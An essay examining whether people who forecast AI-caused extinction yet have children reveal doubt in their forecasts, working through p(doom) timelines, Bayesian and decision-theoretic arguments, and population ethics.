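# Having Children While Believing AI May Kill Everyone: The Debate and the Revealed-Preference Critique

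## The question and where it came from

Some people who say publicly that AI may well kill everyone within a decade or two also have children. Others with much the same forecast have delayed having children or decided against it, and people in both groups have explained their choices in blog posts and forum threads. Critics say that anyone who truly expected the world to end before a child finished school would not start a family, so the parents' forecast can't be entirely sincere. The parents answer that a life can be worth starting even if it may be cut short. The dispute is partly about AI, but at least as much about what others can infer about people's beliefs from their choices.

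In this dispute, an AI-risk believer is someone who publicly says there is a substantial probability that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many such people belong to one of two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to promote clearer thinking, and they were arguing about dangerous AI long before chatbots led more people to take the subject seriously. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some of them settled on malaria nets and others on preventing an AI catastrophe. Their main online forum is the EA Forum. Many people in each community think the danger from AI is small.

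Both groups put numbers on their beliefs and expect those numbers to guide action, which makes the puzzle sharper than it would be elsewhere. When someone puts the risk at 20 percent, others can check whether their choices fit that estimate. Someone who says only that the future looks grim has not committed to very much, so nobody is surprised when they buy a house and have a baby.

A person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe is usually called their p(doom). A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, usually AGI (artificial general intelligence), which matches humans across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A person can have a short timeline and a low p(doom) if they expect powerful AI soon and expect it to go well, or a long timeline and a high p(doom).

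Revealed preference is a method from economics for inferring what people want from what they choose, not from what they say. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in the 1930s to describe consumers. If a shopper keeps buying tea when coffee costs the same, the shopper prefers tea, whatever they tell a pollster. Critics of AI-risk believers extend the method from wants to beliefs, but a couple who have a baby may either privately doubt the forecast or believe it and want the baby anyway.

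### Why a p(doom) needs a period

Published estimates of the risk vary so widely that they may not all measure the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, appears at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton played down his own figure, telling CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

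The figures on that list vary partly because people define "doom" differently. Axios points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The figures also have no dates attached, and the date matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to have a baby.

The annual hazard, *h*, is the probability that catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Three people could all say "10 percent" when one is thinking of the next year, one of the next decade and one of the next century.

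| Period the "10 percent" covers | Annual hazard | Chance of catastrophe before a newborn turns 18 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 85% |
| Ten years | about 1% | 17% |
| One hundred years | about 0.1% | 2% |

The hazard is probably not constant. Believers tend to expect it to stay low until AI systems become much more capable and then to rise steeply. But no plausible adjustment would make the first and last rows similar. The first of these three people expects to lose a child, while the third faces a risk that many parents would treat like other risks they try not to think about.

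Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), did give a time frame. In September 2026 he wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This matches the middle row of the table, though he gave 10% as a minimum. If the same rate continued after that decade, a baby born that month would have at least a one-in-six chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before adulthood.

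Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist blogger, gives a figure that looks twice as bad. In *My AI Opinions*, which was online by June 2026, he puts his p(doom) at 20 percent. But he ties it to an event and not to a calendar. The event is what he calls the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he sees a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want humanity gone. (If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50.)

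To use this estimate, a parent also needs Alexander's timeline. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives even chances that it arrives by 2034 and that the point of no return follows within ten years of its arrival. Adding the two medians gives 2044, the year a child born in 2026 turns 18, though this method is crude and probably gives a date slightly too early. If the 20 percent applies equally whether the point of no return comes early or late, a little under half of it falls within that childhood and the rest comes later. The scenario he considers most likely is somewhat faster, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s, when the same child would be a teenager or close to it.

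Alexander's 20 percent implies less danger over the next ten years than Hubinger's "over 10," even though the headline number is higher. On Alexander's dates, humanity most likely gets through that decade without reaching the point of no return.

Alexander writes that the prospect of an international pause in AI development barely changes his estimate of p(doom), partly because "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay." A pause might postpone a catastrophe for centuries and leave its eventual probability about the same. Ignoring delay is reasonable for someone concerned with the long-run fate of the species, but delay may be most of what matters to a prospective parent, since a catastrophe that comes two centuries late would not affect their child.

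Alexander's p(doom) also depends on how doom is defined. He puts the chance that AIs eliminate humanity at 20 percent. If they do not, he sees a further 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, whether a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. If the 30 percent applies to the remaining 80, the total under the broader definition is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44 percent. That total includes outcomes a child might survive, such as a long life under a bad regime. Some people worry separately about s-risk, the risk of a future with suffering on a vast scale. They distinguish it from extinction, which matters to parents because a child could have a short but happy life before extinction, or a long and terrible one in a future of mass suffering.

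None of these figures is precise. Alexander says his real estimate is a few points above 20 percent if there is no pause and a few points below it if there may be one, and that he rounds both to 20. Still, a rough estimate is far more useful to a family when it covers a specified time period.

### From forum threads to the school run

The public discussion of children and AI risk is only a few years old. In 2022 a LessWrong user asked whether AI timelines had become too short to have children, and the parents and non-parents who answered disagreed. In 2023 someone asked on the same site, *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, just after seeing a tweet in which Yudkowsky wondered when the last human was born who would ever become "employable at intellectual labor." He suggested 2016 or 2020.

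That tweet is about jobs rather than death. The LessWrong user put unemployment, international conflict and x-risk (short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably final) in a single parenthesis, as people in this discussion often do. But these worries affect the decision differently. Extinction would shorten the child's life, while mass unemployment would change what the parents are raising the child for. The user also asked two questions that no probability estimate will settle: how to talk about all this with somebody who has never read LessWrong, and what to do if waiting a few years to decide is not an option.

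Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed whether to have children in a 2023 post advising readers worried about AI. In 2024, Julia Wise, a longtime effective altruist, published an essay on raising children under forecasts that AI may kill everyone. "Mourning a life without AI," from 2025, is one of the sadder pieces in the discussion, from people whose forecasts had changed their plans. The people in these discussions were already familiar with the vocabulary of AI risk.

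That ended in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He gave his figure of over 10 percent in that reply and admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outstrip their supervisors), wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

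Fortune (2026) reported that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," and that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, but now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

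Hardly anything in these posts would have surprised a regular reader of LessWrong, but they reached a new audience. Inside a lab, as Axios put it, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of planes. The difference matters for judging behavior. It isn't very odd to hold the number and carry on with ordinary life if it only expresses a loose unease, but someone who means it the way the head of safety would seems to owe an explanation for doing so.

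Critics immediately questioned whether the warnings were sincere. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the incumbents, a charge that Axios reported alongside the warnings. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon had anticipated the objection and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt." His claim was more credible than most because he had just given up his job over it. Those who agreed with him but stayed could be asked the same question as believers who have babies, which is why they live as they do if they think AI may kill everyone.

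By the end of the month, parents with no stake in that argument shared the fear. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article of September 28, begins with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington. Kinder had dropped her children at elementary school and was walking home, scrolling through posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction, when she stopped, a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. She had left a research post at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to start an organization on AI and jobs. But she told Shammas that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother," and that keeping her children alive had been her first task since she became one.

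*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026) summarizes more of the CNN article in Turkish, so these details are secondhand. Another parent, a writer from outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child. Superintelligent machines were not part of her thinking when her son was born, about three and a half years before the article, but now she is rarely free of the fear of them. A mother from North Carolina traveled to Washington to urge her representatives to stop AI development. Kinder wants mothers to organize.

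Before having a child, the writer near Philadelphia weighed a large danger to the future, as critics say a serious believer should, and went ahead. That danger was something other than AI, and she learned of the AI forecast only after her son was born, so his birth is no evidence of what she thinks about AI. The critics' argument applies only to people who had children after announcing the forecast.

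## The argument that having children shows doubt

The critics' argument applies to believers who had a child after going public with their forecast. Anyone can post "30 percent by 2040" without meaning it, critics say, and in some circles an alarming number may even earn respect. But a child commits the parents to about twenty years of work and expense, and they can't change their minds once it arrives. Critics argue that somebody who expected catastrophe within those twenty years would at least hesitate, because they would probably never see the child grow up. So when believers have children as readily as everyone else, critics conclude that their real estimate is lower than the one they state.

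This argument depends only on the claim that people who really hold the forecast have children less often than people who don't. It doesn't require anyone to be lying, and a single sincere parent doesn't refute it.

The doubtful step in the argument is the one about hesitating to have children. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe during a childhood at one in six, roughly what Hubinger's minimum implies, still thinks the child will most likely grow up. The argument is much stronger against someone who puts the chance at 80 percent.

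The version of the argument about children appears mainly in comments and on social media. Critics who publish under their own names usually apply the same reasoning to other behavior. Sean Goedecke's blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone* reports a common reaction to Coxon's resignation: if you really believed this, "you'd be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter." The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* answers people who ask why believers still save for retirement. Having a child is probably better evidence of doubt than saving for retirement or not bombing datacenters, because a pension contribution is a small commitment compared with a child, and most people would refuse to bomb a building whatever they believed about AI.

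### Liars, bystanders and careless forecasters

Critics who accept the argument still have to explain why the believer's behavior doesn't match the stated number. Some think the believer is insincere and says 20 percent for money or attention. Others grant that the believer means it but think the belief never affects their decisions, much as a smoker can accept the statistics on lung cancer and keep smoking. The believer may also have only a vague worry and have put a careless number on it.

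After Coxon resigned, critics made the charge of insincerity in several forms. The subtitle of Stephen Messer's Fortune commentary, *The death of humanity* (2026), includes the line "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, explains how such talk could raise a lab's valuation, because investors pay for power and a product that could wipe out humanity must be powerful. Others alleged a paid influence campaign. But Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found industry insiders and political groups spreading that allegation, and they have their own reasons to want AI left unregulated.

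In October, Alexander (2026) replied to the commercial version of the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried as those who have one. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also shows that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some believers also risked or gave up money for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

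If stating a probability requires no sacrifice, neither does answering a survey, so the survey mainly shows that people without a commercial motive say the same thing. The warnings from 2013 are harder to dismiss because Amodei had no AI product to sell. Giving up equity is the best answer to the critics because it is the kind of sacrifice they ask for. But it is better evidence about the people who did it than about a colleague who kept the job and had a baby.

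Several people who reject the forecast accept that its believers are sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 but values Coxon's account of what people inside the labs think. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" but Alexander's integrity "inspiring." Goedecke finds the forecast too silly to believe, but he thinks believers have earned the right to be treated as sincere because they spelled out their views for two decades, mostly while the subject was still science fiction.

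The complaint that believers don't act on their belief assumes that they sincerely hold it. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), posted on the website of Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes "Is this some kind of death cult?" as a natural reaction to learning that people in AI labs fear the technology and are still building it at full speed.

A related complaint is about tone. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote a post giving "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would end normal life for his readers within a year. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, questioned the "theory of mind" behind believing such a thing and responding with a lengthy, carefully worded tweet. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports the exchange and tries to answer it. He presumes that the researchers are sincere and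 thinks they have trained themselves to keep a cool head, which they see as taking the danger seriously. He writes that this looks very weird to most people, and that he would be out of his mind if he thought humanity had a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction next year. (Hubinger's figure, one of the two he discusses, covers a decade.) He also suspects that believers enjoy the drama of the apocalypse more than they admit.

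A calm tone seems to me weaker evidence of doubt than having a child, because people can learn to speak calmly about terrible things. A surgeon who sounds calm may still be very worried about the patient.

Other replies address the charge of inaction. Goedecke explains that many researchers expect somebody to build superintelligence whatever they themselves do, and think the first group to succeed will be able to stop all the others. Someone who believes that may feel obliged to get there first. *You can't really bet on doom* says that believers who think stopping AI could work should devote much of their time and money to it, and that many of the prominent ones do, though it concedes that these are the ones people notice. Someone who spends their career trying to prevent the catastrophe is acting on the belief, even if their family life looks like anyone else's. Others deliberately keep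 the forecast out of their private plans, and the EA Forum post *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* recommends something close to that.

Other critics object to the probability estimates themselves. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restates his ten-year figure as a forecast for 2030, which makes it sound much more urgent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such estimates speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification." Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, compares Alexander's 20 percent with the one-in-three chance of extinction given in another of Alexander's posts. According to a satire by Hollis Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker called Alexander's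 odds "moods with decimal points."

This may well be the most plausible of the criticisms, but it doesn't fit easily with the argument that having children shows doubt. If a parent who says "20 percent" means something like "between 3 and 40" and would rather not think about it, having a baby doesn't show that the real figure is lower, because there may be no real figure.

### How far a birth should move an observer

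A reader commenting on the Human Progress newsletter accepts that many believers are sincere but asks, if the movement's main motives were status, funding and influence, "what exactly would be different about its observable behavior?" Behavior is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere and insincere people behave differently. To use births as evidence, we would need to compare how often sincere believers have children with how often doubters do.

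Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number, though the figures here are illustrative because nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that a person sincerely believes the forecast, and that 40 percent of sincere believers in that person's situation would have a child, compared with 50 percent of doubters. Among 100 such people, 32 of the 80 sincere believers and 10 of the 20 doubters would be parents. Of those 42 parents, 32 are sincere, or about 76 percent, so learning that the person had a child lowers the observer's confidence by about four points.

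Suppose instead that only 5 percent of sincere believers would have a child. Then 4 of the 80 sincere people are parents, while the doubters still include 10 parents, and the observer's confidence that a given parent is sincere falls to 29 percent.

| Sincere believers who would have a child | Confidence in sincerity after a birth | Confidence if the person has no child |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
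| 40% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 62% | 86% |
| 5% | 29% | 88% |

*Illustrative figures. The observer starts at 80%, and half of doubters would have a child.*

The argument therefore depends on how rarely sincere believers would have children, which critics tend to assume rather than show. On these numbers, a birth makes insincerity the more likely explanation only if fewer than one in eight sincere believers would have a child. That might be true of people who are nearly certain that everyone will be dead in five years, but it is much less plausible for people who think a child born now will probably reach adulthood.

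### Why one choice cannot fix a belief

Even a critic who knew exactly how much a couple wanted children would face a further difficulty, because the decision also depends on how bad they think it would be for a child to die young in a catastrophe. Let *p* be the couple's probability that catastrophe cuts the child's life short. Let *V* be the value they place on having a child who grows up, and *W* the value they place on having one who doesn't, both compared with having no child. In the standard model of rational choice, they have the child if

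(1 − *p*)*V* + *pW* > 0.

Suppose one couple sets *V* at 100 and *W* at −400, because losing a child that way seems to them far worse than never having had one. They will have a child only if *p* is below 20 percent. A second couple with the same *V* but a *W* of −25 will have a child if *p* is below 80 percent. If a third couple thinks even a short life would be worth having, their *W* is above zero and they will have a child whatever *p* is. If all three couples have children, an observer can't tell from that alone which of them think *p* is low.

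Economists call this an identification problem. Different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice, so an observer can't infer from the choice alone which combination is right. Robert Aumann gave a well-known example in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory infers people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. A man loves his wife, who has an even chance of surviving an operation. He must choose between a bet that pays $100 if she lives and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. He will probably bet on his wife, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who inferred his beliefs from the bet would wrongly conclude that he thought her chances were better than even.

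*You can't really bet on doom* makes a similar point about money. Not saving for retirement is a poor signal that someone expects doom, because many people care little about the distant future or are bad at saving.

People's job choices are equally ambiguous evidence of how worried they are. Christiano is on Alexander's list of people who left AI companies and warned about the danger, but by the time Alexander published it, Christiano had gone back to OpenAI. A critic could take his return to mean that he isn't very frightened, but according to Goedecke, Christiano said he joined because he feared a loss of control.

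Critics can answer that they can compare many people instead of guessing at one person's motives. Some couples dread losing a child more than others do, but if that dread is unrelated to their forecasts, the differences should roughly cancel out in a large group. Among people of similar age and income who once said they wanted children, those with a p(doom) of 50 percent should have fewer children than those with a p(doom) of 5 percent. If they don't, their forecasts probably have little influence on their decisions. This comparison could still mislead, since people with very high forecasts may differ in other ways, such as being more absorbed in their work.

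A critic may do better to follow one person as their forecast changes. Someone who wanted two children when they put the risk at 5 percent, and wants two just as much when they put it at 50 percent, has probably kept roughly the same values. Their age and relationship may have changed, but the critic can at least ask about those.

Neither method would fully settle the matter. A couple who think even a short life is worth starting would not change their plans if the forecast worsened, and neither would a couple who never believed the forecast. The simplest way to tell them apart would be to ask people in advance what probability of extinction would deter them from having a child, then see whether they stick to it.

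### Whether believers can pass the test

Believers can reasonably complain that critics find fault with them whatever they do. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Victor Tangermann describes researchers who expect AI to end the world before they grow old. These researchers had changed their plans to match their forecast, yet Futurism ran the article under the label "AI Death Cult," which is much like the name *Contra Scott on SURA* imagines for people who carry on building AI. When Coxon resigned over his fears, Hamiel wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory." Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and Wennerberg says that people may call them mad but nobody would accuse them of not believing.

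The critics who call believers insincere are mostly different people from those who call them fanatical, so they aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. One critic could also make both charges consistently, by thinking that some believers only pretend to accept the forecast and that the rest are foolish to accept it.

A critic would be unfair to count both having a child and deciding not to have one as signs of insincerity. Under Bayes' rule, if having a child is evidence that a believer is insincere, having none must be evidence that they are sincere. But in the table, even when a birth lowers confidence in a believer's sincerity from 80 percent to 29, childlessness raises it only to 88, because half of the doubters have no children either. A believer who gave up having a family to prove their sincerity would therefore convince hardly anyone.

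## The argument that having children fits a high risk estimate

People who have children while believing AI may kill everyone generally don't think a high risk estimate gives them much reason to stay childless. Some say a short life can still be a good one. Others say the forecast may be wrong, in which case they would want a family. Many also point to earlier generations, who had children when half of all babies died young or when nuclear war seemed close.

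### Whether a short life is worth starting

In 2022, a LessWrong user asked whether AI timelines had become too short to have children. They had always expected to have children, but the thought had recently become distressing. They doubted that a childhood could be truly happy without hope for the future, and they didn't see how a parent could avoid mourning from the first day.

Several people replied that this gets childhood wrong. The parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, with no thought of the future at all. The most forceful answer came from someone who was expecting a child that year and had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. This person placed themselves among the gloomiest forecasters anywhere and offered the coming birth as an example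 of acting on one's beliefs. Critics would read the same birth as a sign of doubt. (The parent-to-be did make an exception for people who expect disaster within about two years, since the hardest part of parenting comes first.)

In the 2023 thread, a commenter reported asking two children, aged 9 and 7, about being born into a world that might end in the next few years. Both said they were very glad to exist. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), reports the same answer from her older kids. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time by the age of one or so, and that even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. She admits there isn't good data on children's happiness, and her readers disputed one piece of evidence she uses, a U-shaped curve of happiness over the lifespan in which childhood is one of the high points.

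The children's answers are weak evidence. A seven-year-old probably can't picture everyone dying, and few children would tell a parent that they wish they had never been born. A deeper problem is that never being conceived isn't a loss to anyone, as ceasing to exist would be to a living child. A commenter on Wise's essay made roughly this objection, arguing that someone who never exists has no point of view, so it makes no sense to say that being born was better for them.

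Another reader recognized this as an old dispute in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. On the total view, a happy life adds good to the world, and a short happy life adds less. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody, and no child is worse off because a couple decided against having one. But an early death does harm the child who dies. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, and a child who dies at five may lose 75 years. So on this view, having a baby risks harming a child very badly, while staying childless harms no child.

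This objection is hard to limit to children who die young. If 75 lost years outweigh five happy ones, then a person who dies at 80 might also have been better off unborn, because they lose centuries compared with someone who could live to 1,000. One LessWrong commenter made that comparison and concluded that everybody dies young in a sense. Unless nobody should ever have had children, the lost years must make the short life less good than it could have been, but not worse than no life at all. Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to create any human life, can accept that nobody should have had children, but then the argument depends little on AI.

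An antinatalist on LessWrong offered a harder case: no parent sets out to have a child who they know will die of cancer at ten. Somebody replied that the child with cancer dies while their classmates grow up, whereas extinction would kill everyone born that day at about the same time. That answers the complaint that the child has been singled out, but the child still loses as many years. It may matter more that the parents of the child with cancer have to live on after the death, and that they knew it would happen, while a parent who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent expects the child to grow up.

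The parents' own feelings count too. A new parent who commented on Wise's essay described the unexpected weight of badly wanting to give a daughter a good world and being unable to ensure it. A mother in the 2023 thread had assumed before her first baby that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. But a month after the birth, she suddenly felt that having the baby would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day, and she was now expecting her second.

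Wise says her argument assumes the worst case is death. She hasn't worked out what to think if the worst case is a dystopia or torture (the s-risk worry), and she advises anyone undecided to think about that more.

### How much life a forecast leaves

If a short life is worth starting, it still matters how short it is likely to be. Suppose that an AI catastrophe is the only thing that could kill the child and that the annual hazard *h* never changes. The chance that the child is alive after *n* years is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. Adding up those chances from *n* = 0 to *n* = 79 gives the number of their first 80 years that a newborn can expect to begin:

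(1 − (1 − *h*)^80) / *h*

At a risk of 10 percent per decade, the minimum Hubinger gave for the next decade, *h* is about 1.05 percent and the newborn can expect to live about 54 of the 80 years. At 50 percent per decade, *h* is about 6.7 percent and the newborn can expect to live about 15 years.

The danger may instead come all at once, for example when the first superintelligence appears. If a child faces a single 50 percent risk of death at age five and none before or after, they get five years for certain and an even chance of another 75, so their expected lifespan is 42.5 years.

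| Risk of catastrophe | Expected years out of 80 | Chance of reaching 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade | 54 | 83% |
| 50%, once, at age 40 | 60 | 100% |
| 50%, once, at age 5 | 42.5 | 50% |
| 50% per decade | 15 | 29% |

The timing of a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. At a steady risk of 10 percent per decade, the chance of catastrophe at some point in the 80 years is 57 percent. That is higher than a single 50 percent risk at age five, but the child's life expectancy is about 12 years longer because much of the risk falls in adulthood. Moving the single risk from age five to age 40 adds 17.5 years to life expectancy without changing the probability.

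An average can also mislead. With the single risk at age five, half of children die at five and half reach 80, so none lives the average of 42.5 years. Parents who especially dread a death in childhood will want to count it separately. Suppose they score each year of life as one point and subtract a penalty if the child dies before 18. No forecast can determine how large this penalty should be. At a risk of 10 percent per decade, it has to exceed about 315 points for staying childless to score higher. With the single risk at age five it has to exceed 85, and at 50 percent per decade only about 21.

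Stopping at 80 years also leaves out the much longer lives some believers hope for if AI goes well. *Mourning a life without AI* puts its writer's expected lifespan in the billions of years, which would far exceed every figure in the table.

### Plans that pay off if the world goes on

All of these sums take the forecast as given, but believers know it could be wrong. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thought that AGI, if built reasonably soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value. But he wasn't sure that anybody would build it soon, and his advice rests on the claim that "Normal Life is Worth Living," even for people whose near-term p(doom) is very high. A normal future could still happen, and being unprepared for one causes stress now. People who have given up a great deal for a prediction also find it harder to admit that they were wrong. He therefore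 tells readers that they should mostly keep saving for retirement, and that they shouldn't run up debts in the expectation that everyone will die before the money is due.

He favors having children, and hedging is only part of the reason. Repeating the argument about short lives, he writes that kids make the world better "even if the world then ends," and that he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all." He also thinks children give their parents hope and something to protect, and teach people things that help in thinking about AI. He would reconsider for a very small number of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger, but tells the reader they aren't one of them. Wise thinks people doing important work on AI may reasonably put either the work or their family life first, but that it would be corrosive if forgoing children became a way to show dedication.

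A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* wrote that if the universe has a 95 percent chance of vanishing overnight, you should plan for the other 5 percent, when you will want your retirement savings. Someone in the 2023 thread applied the same logic to having children, arguing that there is almost nothing to lose because having them is great if AI goes well and won't matter if AI kills everyone.

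This argument works much better for retirement saving than for having children. If AI kills everyone, someone who saved for retirement has only given up some spending, but a parent has created a person who will be killed. Two people made similar points in reply. One thought that parents would live with far more anguish, and the other pointed out that the child might care about dying.

Under the earlier formula, this objection matters more as the chance of catastrophe rises. If a couple assigns a value of 100 to a child who grows up, and the chance of catastrophe during childhood is 50 percent, they should go ahead as long as they rate a life cut short above −100. The hedge can therefore work even for people who think such a life would be very bad. At 95 percent, they must rate it above about −5, so they can't rely on the hedge alone and must also believe that a short life is roughly neutral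 or better.

Still, putting off children is harder to reverse than putting off saving for a pension, which favors the hedge. People who stop saving at 30 can start again at 40, but those who put off having children may no longer be able to have them by the time they learn that the forecast was wrong. One of the people who answered in 2022 asked the original poster to imagine having given up having children because of a catastrophe that never came.

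The EA Forum post that recommends leaving life plans mostly alone starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI this century. The writer habitually divides long-range forecasts like this by at least five, because the world is complicated and specific predictions often fail, and gets 2 percent. By the writer's figures, that is about twice the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash and far below the 14 percent risk of dying of cancer, and neither of those stops people from having children. But a commenter noted that the title suggested an argument for people who think the risk is high, while the post mainly argues that the risk is low. Critics could agree with the post, because a parent who privately divides the forecast by five holds the lower estimate that they suspected.

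The argument for hedging also weakens as a normal future becomes less likely. Mowshowitz had suggested that AI might stall for lack of training data, or that regulation might keep it from changing much. A later commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post wrote that its core messages were still true but needed updating for 2025. Somebody replied that those futures now looked less likely than world leaders recognizing the danger and adopting a halfway sensible policy.

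Wise acts on both arguments. Her children go to school, partly because she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal future. She also tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when the travel means missing school. The forecast has changed how she raises her children, which an observer who looked only at whether she had them would miss.

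### Children born under earlier threats

In the 1980s, the parents of one of Wise's friends asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. The priest said yes, and the friend was born. Wise also quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people doing "sensible and human things," including bathing the children, though she thinks the passage gives too little weight to trying hard to prevent the catastrophe. Mowshowitz also makes the comparison with nuclear war. He says that staff at RAND, the think tank that planned American nuclear strategy, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough, but a LessWrong reader who looked for a source couldn't find one.

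The priest's advice looks wise partly because the war didn't happen. One of Wise's commenters wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings and their children would say about the Lewis passage. The size of the risk matters too. Mowshowitz calls the nuclear threat "small but very real" and says it shouldn't radically change how most people live. That seems reasonable for a small risk, but it doesn't show that people should live the same way when they think catastrophe is likely.

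Historical child mortality is closer in size to a high estimate of AI risk. In 1800 about half of all babies died before their fifth birthday, and a commenter in the 2022 thread asked whether the original poster would still have wanted children then. Another commenter replied that smallpox threatened each child separately, while an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none. If four children each had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, their parents had about a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one grow up. If the four share a single 50 percent risk, that chance falls to 50 percent. Parents who mainly want at least one child to reach adulthood would therefore have had much better odds in the past. But the parents in the first case also had about a 94 percent chance of grieving for at least one child, which parents would not do if they died in the same catastrophe as their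 children.

High birth rates in the past also don't show that parents weighed the risk of their children dying young and accepted it. Most had no reliable contraception, and many needed children to work the land and support them in old age. Anyone who treats those births as a considered judgment about short lives is inferring beliefs and values from behavior, just as critics do with people who believe AI may kill everyone.

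### What Alexander has and hasn't argued

Someone in the 2022 thread recommended Alexander's essay *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021) as still relevant, but most of it doesn't apply to extinction. Alexander argued that climate change will be very bad but won't end civilization, and that a child in a rich country will probably notice little change in daily life. He also argued that if the people most worried about the climate have no children, emissions will barely fall and the next generation will have fewer voters who care. He estimated that parents could offset a child's lifetime emissions for about $30,000.

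Another commenter pointed out that AI might make those children's lives much shorter, while Alexander's case depends on climate change not doing so. The point about voters also fails if the decisive years for AI come before the child can vote. The concern about emissions has no real counterpart with AI, since having a baby doesn't make AI more dangerous.

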